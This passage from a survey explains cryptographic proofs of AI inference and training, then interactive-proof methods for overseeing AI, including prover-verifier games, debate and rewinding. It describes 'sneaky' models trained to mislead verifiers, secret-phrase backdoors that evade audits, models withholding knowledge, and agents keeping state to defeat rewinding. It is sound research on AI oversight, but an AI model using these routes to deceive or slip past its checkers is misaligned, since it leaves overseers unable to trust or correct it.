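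Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals the entries at 153 freshly chosen random places in the table for every block of weights. The entries are values of a low-degree polynomial, so half a table determines the rest, and anyone who collected about 19,000 proofs could calculate all the weights. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

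Companies are also starting to sell such proofs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and claimed to have made proofs of inference practical. Attestable's system was limited to 16,000 tokens and rounded the matrix products to integers, and the company described its measurements as alpha results.

### The model in the proof and the model in use

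Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results to a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum depends on the order of the additions. This order can change with the hardware and the number of requests in a batch. A tiny difference in a sum can change one token and then every token after it. Proof systems avoid this by defining an integer version of the model, but this version differs slightly from the original.

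Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it answers 81.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for the original and 83.0% for an ordinary 8-bit version. Storing some of the numbers in attention with 12 bits instead of 8 would recover about a third of the loss in predicting text, but Solberg estimates that proofs would take 30% to 68% longer.

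Song objects that such a proof is about a model that the provider doesn't run. When the version in the proof and the version being served choose different tokens, an honest provider can't prove its reply. These failures also depend on hidden numbers inside the model, so each one reveals a little about those numbers to customers. Solberg proposes serving the integer version itself. His software generates replies as fast as an 8-bit floating-point version when handling one request, and at 79% of that version's speed when handling 32 at once.

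Song proposes leaving the floating-point model as it is. The provider commits to the numbers the model produced while writing the reply, and the verifier checks a random sample of steps, allowing for ordinary rounding errors. By default, the verifier takes 105 samples from each of three groups of steps. A provider that cheated on half the work in a group would pass with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. With the Fiat-Shamir transform, its chance of passing at least once in 2⁶⁴ attempts would be about 2⁻⁴¹.

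But the limit allows a provider to cheat on slightly less than half and always pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth would require 691 samples per group, and proofs would take about 6.6 times as much computation. The prototype, with only 153 samples in total, took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Song has not yet proved that this version is zero-knowledge.

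### Training and tests

A proof of training is much more demanding because it has to cover every training step. Each step runs the model on some data, works backwards through it to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Sanjam Garg and colleagues defined such proofs in 2023 and tested them on logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Kaizen, published in 2024, made it easier to combine the proofs of many steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

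A proof of training can hide the data but not the procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the verifier has to know the training procedure to check the proof, although companies often treat the procedure as a trade secret. Once a company has proved its training run, it can answer questions about the hidden data. In ZkAudit, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), an auditor chooses a function, and the company publishes the function's result with a proof. For example, an auditor could ask how many books from a given list are in the training data.

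Liang and colleagues avoid proving the training at all. They prove how well the finished model does:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure. It could be how well the model predicts text, the difference in its performance between two groups of people, or how it responds to harmful requests.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test data.
4. The developer proves the model's score on these data without revealing the weights.

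The developer must commit to the model before the auditor reveals the test, or the developer could train the model on the answers. A sigma protocol follows the same order, with the prover committing before the verifier sends a challenge. The work required doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

For texts of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. These times cover the main operations, which they measured separately, so a complete proof may take longer. Although the method is called a proof of training, it doesn't show which data the developer used, so it would accept a model trained entirely on stolen text.

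### Running the model again, or trusting a chip

A trusted auditor who has the weights and the full prompt can run the model again. The published version of *TOPLOC* makes this work despite variation in floating-point results. The provider stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal numbers for every 32 new tokens. The auditor recomputes these numbers and accepts small differences. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms, and checking a reply took less time than generating it.

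This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof and is usually the better choice for open models. If the model is secret, the auditor becomes another party that could leak the weights. Using several independent checkers takes more computation and creates what *VeriLLM* (2025) calls the verifier's dilemma, in which each checker is tempted to skip the work and rely on the others.

Cryptography can also reduce the amount of recomputation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the model's internal values in a Merkle tree and opens only those along a random path. In the paper's comparison on a model with 7 billion parameters, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof and 2.4 seconds to verify it. The new method commits in 5.8 milliseconds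 and verifies in about 12 milliseconds, but its proofs are 3.4 megabytes. The proofs also contain some of the weights, and checking a random path can miss an isolated error.

Hardware attestation uses a special chip that runs the model in protected memory and signs a statement of which software it is running, with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. This protects the weights and the customer's data without the computation a proof requires, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes joint research on such a system. Song objects that customers have to trust the manufacturer's keys and software, and also trust that nobody can extract secrets from the chip by, for example, measuring its power use. The method also works only on certain chips. A proof requires none of this trust, but its constraints can have gaps like those in Google's first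 program. Anthropic has computer-checked proofs of FlashProve's protocol, but it has only tested the programs that implement it.

### What the commitment leaves open

If a model replies that 91 is a prime number, the provider can prove that the committed model gave this reply, but the reply is still false because 91 is 7 × 13. Showing that an answer is right would need a different kind of protocol, in which the model justifies the answer in a way that the verifier can check.

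Solberg warns that customers must never take the commitment to the model from the server that answers them. Anyone can recompute an open model's commitment from its published weights, but if the weights are secret, a company could commit to a small model, sell it under the name of a larger one, and still give a valid proof for every reply. A proof of the model's test score makes this harder only if the replies are proved against the same commitment. Otherwise the company could have one model tested and use another for its customers.

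A model can score well on tests and still be unsafe. A developer could train it to behave well unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, which the auditor's questions would almost never include. A proof of training could rule this out only if the auditor also examined the training procedure and data for such a trick.

Some people want to use proofs of training in international agreements on advanced AI. States could show that a training run stayed within an agreed amount of computation, or left out certain data, without revealing the model. Supporters argue that the method has to exist before negotiations start, because states won't agree to limits that nobody can check. They also argue that the proofs may add only a few percent to the cost of training.

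Today's proofs are far from that target. *VeriLLM* put the overhead of cryptographic proofs at several orders of magnitude. The newest measurements for inference are lower, at 17 to 93 times, but training is harder to prove. Even a proof with little overhead would cover only the runs that a state declares. To find a secret data centre, inspectors would need other evidence, such as records of chip sales or electricity use.

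## Can these protocols check an AI that knows more than its checker?

A proof of inference can show which model gave a reply, but customers would rather have a proof that the reply is right. Interactive proofs seem suited to this because they let a weak verifier check the claims of a powerful prover it doesn't trust. Several research groups have therefore proposed treating an AI model as the prover and a person or a smaller, more trusted model as the verifier. Scalable oversight is AI safety researchers' term for the general problem of supervising a system whose work its supervisors can't do themselves or lack the resources to check.

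### What the theorems require

The theorems about interactive proofs apply only to formal statements, which are true or false by fixed rules. They can cover a claim like "this graph has a three-colouring" but not one like "this plan is wise". The verifier must also be able to carry out the final check itself, such as comparing the colours at the two ends of an edge.

Soundness has to hold whatever the prover does. People can prove that it does for a verifier whose program they know, but not for a tired human reader, and they have no general method for proving it for a neural network.

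Finally, the honest prover must be able to carry out the protocol. Cryptographers usually require it to run in polynomial time when given a witness, which is how *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) defines an efficient prover. An AI model has a harder task because it must first find the witness and then follow the protocol without error.

Mathematical proofs in Lean meet these conditions. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program can check every step. The theorem is the statement, the proof is the witness, and the program checks whether they match. If the proof passes and the checker has no bugs, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, whether a mathematician, a language model or a fraudster wrote the proof. The check needs no interaction or random challenges. People still have to read the theorem and confirm that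 it expresses what they intended. Google's first proof about its quantum circuits failed at this step.

The claim that a theorem has a Lean proof of at most a million symbols is an NP statement, so it can be proved in zero knowledge. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes how someone with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, could convince experts that they have one while revealing only an upper bound on its length. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh published zkPi, a system for proving Lean theorems in zero knowledge. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) cites zkPi alongside similar systems for other formal claims, such as that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment.

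No program can decide whether a summary of a 300-page report is faithful or whether a plan is wise, so somebody has to judge. Software can confirm that a summary's quotations and figures match the report, but the summary can still leave out the most important finding. Whether a plan is wise depends on what will happen if people follow it and on what they value.

### Models that prove their answers

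In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to work within the theorems' conditions. A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves it correct to a verifier that people have written by hand and analysed mathematically. A sound verifier helps users decide whether to believe a particular answer, whereas a test score only measures how often the model is right on average.

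They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which has a very short proof. Suppose the model says the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12. The verifier can check that 12 divides both. To show that nothing larger does, the model supplies the multipliers 1 and −2, which give 1 × 84 − 2 × 36 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 also divides this difference, so it can't be larger than 12. A claim of 6 would fail because every sum of multiples of 84 and 36 is a multiple of 12, and a claim of 24 would fail because 24 doesn't divide 36.

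The model was small, with 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues compared several ways of training it:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Records of successful proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Records that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

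The last model is right slightly less often than the first, but it is more useful when mistakes matter. Its proof fails on about 4% of questions, and the user then knows to ask again or look elsewhere. The first model is wrong on only 0.2% of questions, but nothing marks those answers as wrong.

Amit and colleagues also proved that training on records of successful proofs works if the model's agreement with the records is a concave function of its weights, meaning roughly that it has a single peak. This condition doesn't generally hold for neural networks. The number of training steps in their bound grows with the square of the number of tokens the prover sends, so short proofs should be easier to learn.

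Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors almost instantly, so the task doesn't require a neural network. The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers when a verifier exists. Amit and colleagues don't address which tasks have one. They count earlier systems that write formal proofs, in geometry or in Lean, as self-proving models for particular kinds of proof.

### Training the verifier too

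If nobody can write a verifier for a task, developers can try to train one. In 2021 Cem Anil, Guodong Zhang, Yuhuai Wu and Roger Grosse proposed the prover–verifier game, in which one network learns to convince a second, which learns to judge correctly. They studied which rules lead to a good proof system once neither player can gain by changing its strategy, and tested the idea on toy problems.

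Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied a version of the game to large language models at OpenAI. The task was grade-school mathematics, and all the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples that included solutions from earlier rounds.
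2. A much larger model learned to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.

For comparison, they trained a model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

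Over successive rounds of the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's and correct much more often, though still less often than those of the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. The flaws in the sneaky solutions became subtler, and the contractors spotted fewer of them, but that finding comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues consider potentially flawed.

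Training went well when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

Soundness is a much weaker guarantee here than in the earlier theorems. Kirchner and colleagues require the verifier to resist only provers of the same model family, and could test it against only a few attacks. A verifier a hundredth of the prover's size withstood all of them after the first round, while one a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable for several more rounds. They also prove that the ideal game leads to a complete and sound verifier, but the theorem assumes a prover that can compute any function, and they note that real models don't meet this assumption.

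The method also needs questions with known answers, because the training rewards depend on whether each solution is correct. Such answers are scarce where an AI knows more than its checkers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be clear on questions with known answers will stay clear on others, but they didn't test this.

Later work tries to remove the legibility tax or make the theory more realistic. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains a translator to rewrite a solver model's solutions so that they are easier to check, without changing the solver. It reports clearer solutions with no loss of accuracy, but leaves tests with human readers to future work. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has existing models question each other, with no further training, to decide whether to answer or abstain. It acknowledges that the formal guarantees of interactive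 proofs don't transfer to this setting. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person as the verifier. It allows for failures of two assumptions in an earlier version of the theory, an ideal verifier and independent rounds, and bounds the effect of each failure separately.

### Neural interactive proofs

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares several such games within one framework. It criticises the original game because the prover sends only one message, and shows that the game's solutions don't always correspond to valid proof systems. The paper's own protocol, nip, lets the two networks hold a conversation, and mnip adds a second prover that can't communicate with the first. In the table below, debate and the Merlin–Arthur classifier (mac) both have two competing provers, who in debate argue for opposite answers. The problem-class column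 shows what each protocol could handle with ideal players.

| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Rounds | Problem class | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adp (Anil and co-authors) | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP | no |
| debate | 2 | 1 | many | PSPACE | no |
| mac | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA | no |
| nip | 1 | 1 | many | PSPACE | no |
| mnip | 2 | 1 | many | NEXP | no |
| zk-nip | 1 | 3 | many | PSPACE | yes |
| zk-mnip | 2 | 3 | many | NEXP | yes |

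PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and MA is a version of NP in which the verifier may toss coins.

The three verifiers in the zero-knowledge versions are the usual one, a dishonest one and a simulator. The simulator learns to imitate the conversation between the prover and the dishonest verifier, while the dishonest verifier learns to ask questions that make the imitation fail. Training penalises the prover for any difference between the real and simulated conversations. The usual definition of zero knowledge requires simulation only for true statements. Hammond and Adam-Day want the verifier to learn nothing beyond the answer even when the answer is no, so their simulator receives the correct answer and has to imitate conversations about every input.

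In their first experiment, the task was to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic. They used 10,000 random graphs with about ten vertices each, and limited the verifier's network so that it could not always tell alone. With nip, the verifier learned to recognise isomorphic pairs almost perfectly, while the other protocols they compared brought no improvement. A verifier can pick a random vertex in one graph and ask the prover to find a similar one in the other, but this is impossible under adp because the verifier sends no messages. In the zero-knowledge version, increasing the penalty on the prover tended to reduce the difference between real and simulated conversations but did not eliminate it, so the result measures leakage and does not prove that nothing leaks.

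The task in the second experiment was to judge whether a Python program does what its description says. For each programming problem, Hammond and Adam-Day took two human solutions and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one. The typical bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of training. All the protocols beat a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip did best, with a gain of about 11% in accuracy. But a change to the training procedure also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so some of the gain may be due to a weak baseline.

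Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods are "far from being ready to enforce safety in complex real-world applications". They write that the strength of the theorems doesn't carry over to machine learning as it does to cryptography. They also point out that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill that could later be used to manipulate people.

### Human judgement as an oracle

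Another line of research starts from the theorems and examines how much human judgement they can accommodate. The sum-check protocol ends with the verifier computing a polynomial at a random point such as (5,7). A lawyer could judge the four passages of a contract numbered (0,0) to (1,1), but there is no passage (5,7) to judge. Theorists therefore model the lawyer as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without explaining its answers. A theorem relativises if it remains true whatever the oracle is. The theorem IP = PSPACE relies on polynomials like those in sum-check and does not relativise.

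Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, does relativise. Two AI models defend opposite answers in front of a judge. For example, one debater might claim that a graph's first ten vertices can be coloured so that every colouring of the rest leaves some edge joining two vertices of the same colour. That debater colours the ten vertices, and the opponent colours the others. The first debater then points to an edge, and the judge checks only that edge. If both play perfectly, the debater with the right answer wins. Debates of this kind can settle every problem in PSPACE.

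Perfect play in a debate may take exponential time. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time. In the simplest case, one model writes out every step of a long piece of work, the other disputes a step, and the judge examines that step. They showed that a fixed number of human judgements is enough to check any polynomial-time computation, however many human judgements the computation itself uses.

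Debate works only if the opponent can find the faulty step. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. The opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but it can't say which range holds a factor without factoring the number. Beth Barnes described this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in 2020. To address it, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the opponent estimate how likely each step is to be true instead of locating the flaw. The method needs a stability condition, roughly that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences between these estimates.

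Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. People need oversight most when they can't be sure that any model is truthful. Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover. A known theorem rules this out for arbitrary oracles, because if a result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, and these follow no pattern, the verifier has to check them all. But checking becomes possible if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change.

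Suppose a model reaches a verdict by combining 10,000 small judgements, and the verdict would survive errors in 1% of them. The model writes down all the judgements and proves, with ordinary methods, that they lead to the verdict. If the verdict is wrong, more than 1% of the judgements must be wrong. A person who checks 459 of them at random has less than a 1% chance of missing every error. Chen and colleagues use short checksums to prevent the model from changing its list of judgements after it learns which ones the person will check.

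Chen and colleagues consider robustness natural, since people make mistakes and a verdict that one careless answer could reverse isn't worth much. If a task isn't robust, they suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This seems too optimistic for many safety questions. One of their own examples is a long contract in which every passage must be correct. If one clause in 10,000 is harmful, 459 random checks find it less than 5% of the time. Asking three people about each clause doesn't help, because the harmful clause still accounts for only one judgement in 10,000. The same is true of a single backdoor in a large program. (This objection is an inference from the definition of robustness, not a published result.)

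### Rewinding the model

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the verifier may control the computer the prover runs on. In proofs based on hash functions, the prover commits to a long table so that it can't adapt the entries to the verifier's questions. If the prover is an AI model, the verifier can instead save the model's state as soon as it has computed the table, ask for one entry, restore the saved state and ask for another. The model doesn't remember the earlier question, so its answers can't depend on one another. This makes the commitment unnecessary, much as questioning separated provers does.

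For robust computations, the protocol needs neither a truthful prover nor any cryptographic assumption. A prover with unlimited computing power can cheat successfully with probability at most 1/3, and repeating the protocol reduces this probability. The number of human judgements depends only on how robust the computation is. After a one-time preparation, the verifier's time depends on that robustness and on the length of the input and output, but not on the length of the computation.

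Guan and colleagues tested the protocol by replacing the human judge with a small image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The largest computation queried the classifier 67 million times, while the verifier needed about 76 queries for a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰. Verification was faster than running the whole computation when the computation made more than about seven million queries, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. A rough calculation suggests that each of the verifier's queries must have had about a 30% chance of exposing a false result, so the computation could probably tolerate wrong answers to nearly a third of its queries, which few real decisions could.

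They also compared rewinding with Flock, a fast conventional proof system for a hash function. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast without the commitments. Guan and colleagues also want to avoid cryptography for another reason: AI systems may break it. They cite the claimed disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis and a faster method for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves that works only if those claims are right.

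The protocol's soundness fails if the prover can write to storage that the verifier doesn't reset. An AI agent that can save files, use the web or send messages to other agents would have to lose that access during the proof. Customers who use a model over the internet can't rewind it, so the method suits developers who are training or testing their own models.

### Whether the reasons should stay hidden

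Most of these protocols aren't zero-knowledge, and it isn't clear that they should be. Hammond and Adam-Day mention that zero knowledge might help prevent people from copying a model by questioning it. A zero-knowledge proof would give a copier nothing beyond the answer, but the copier could still train another model on the answers, so the protection is only partial.

There is more reason to hide the witness when it is dangerous or private. A model could prove that it has found a security flaw without revealing it, and a hospital could prove that a program reached a certain conclusion from patient records without disclosing the records. Both are formal claims about running programs, so they fit the existing theory.

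An overseer usually wants to see an AI's reasoning, not have it hidden. Kirchner and colleagues, for example, train models to write solutions in which people can find mistakes. If someone proved the Riemann hypothesis in zero knowledge, mathematicians would know that it was true but not why. By definition, a zero-knowledge proof gives the verifier no new ability beyond knowing that the statement is true, so overseers who saw only such proofs would not get better at checking the next one. Hiding the witness also makes it harder to notice that the statement being proved was badly chosen, as happened with Google's circuits. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives conditions under which a conversation with a person stays zero-knowledge, but only if the person follows the protocol, and people who want to understand an answer tend to ask further questions.

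### Getting out what a model knows

The extractor obtains a secret from a prover by rewinding it. This looks like a useful model for finding out what an AI system knows, since developers can rewind their own systems as often as they like.

But an extractor needs to recognise the witness as well as rewind the prover. Otherwise it would have responses but could not identify the secret. In Schnorr's protocol, it can confirm that it has computed the right exponent by checking that 2⁷ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23.

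Some questions about AI models have such a test. Suppose developers suspect that a model has learned an input that crashes a certain program. They can restart the model a thousand times with different prompts, run the program on every input it outputs, and stop when the program crashes. If they ask why a business plan will fail, a thousand restarts may produce fifty different reasons. No program can pick out the correct one, or determine whether any of them was in the model's weights before they asked.

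The definition of a proof of knowledge also seems to leave a gap, because the guarantee covers only provers that convince the verifier. If a model never offers a crashing input, it hasn't proved that it knows one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract one from it. Overseers worry especially about knowledge that a model withholds, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### The case for and against

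The best argument for treating AI models as provers is that soundness depends only on the verifier. Amit and colleagues stress that people can establish it by analysing the verifier's program, and that it then holds for every model. A developer could prove a verifier sound today and use it on a model ten years from now without understanding that model or trusting the company behind it. By contrast, tests and studies of a model's internal workings have to be redone for each new model. Chen, Guan and their co-authors, who extend the theory to human judgement, also aim for soundness that holds for every model.

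Some evidence also supports looser versions of these protocols. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised to find that as solutions became easier for small models to check, they also became easier for people to check. This suggests that training against a weak artificial verifier can help human overseers even when no theorem guarantees it.

The best argument against the template is that its guarantees don't hold in the cases that led people to propose it. Hammond and Adam-Day say this about their own results, and *Trust but Verify* says it about models that question each other without further training. When the verifier is a person or a neural network, nobody can show that it resists every prover. A more capable model may find arguments that no test included. The word "proof" could then make people more confident than the evidence justifies.

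How much this matters depends on how much of the work people give to AI systems can be stated as formal claims. Mathematics, code with a precise specification and quantum circuits all qualify. When advising on a plan, a model could prove that the budget adds up and the schedule is feasible, but a person would still need to judge the assumptions about what customers will want. Writing the specification also takes judgement, and an AI system that helps write it could introduce a mistake before any proof begins.
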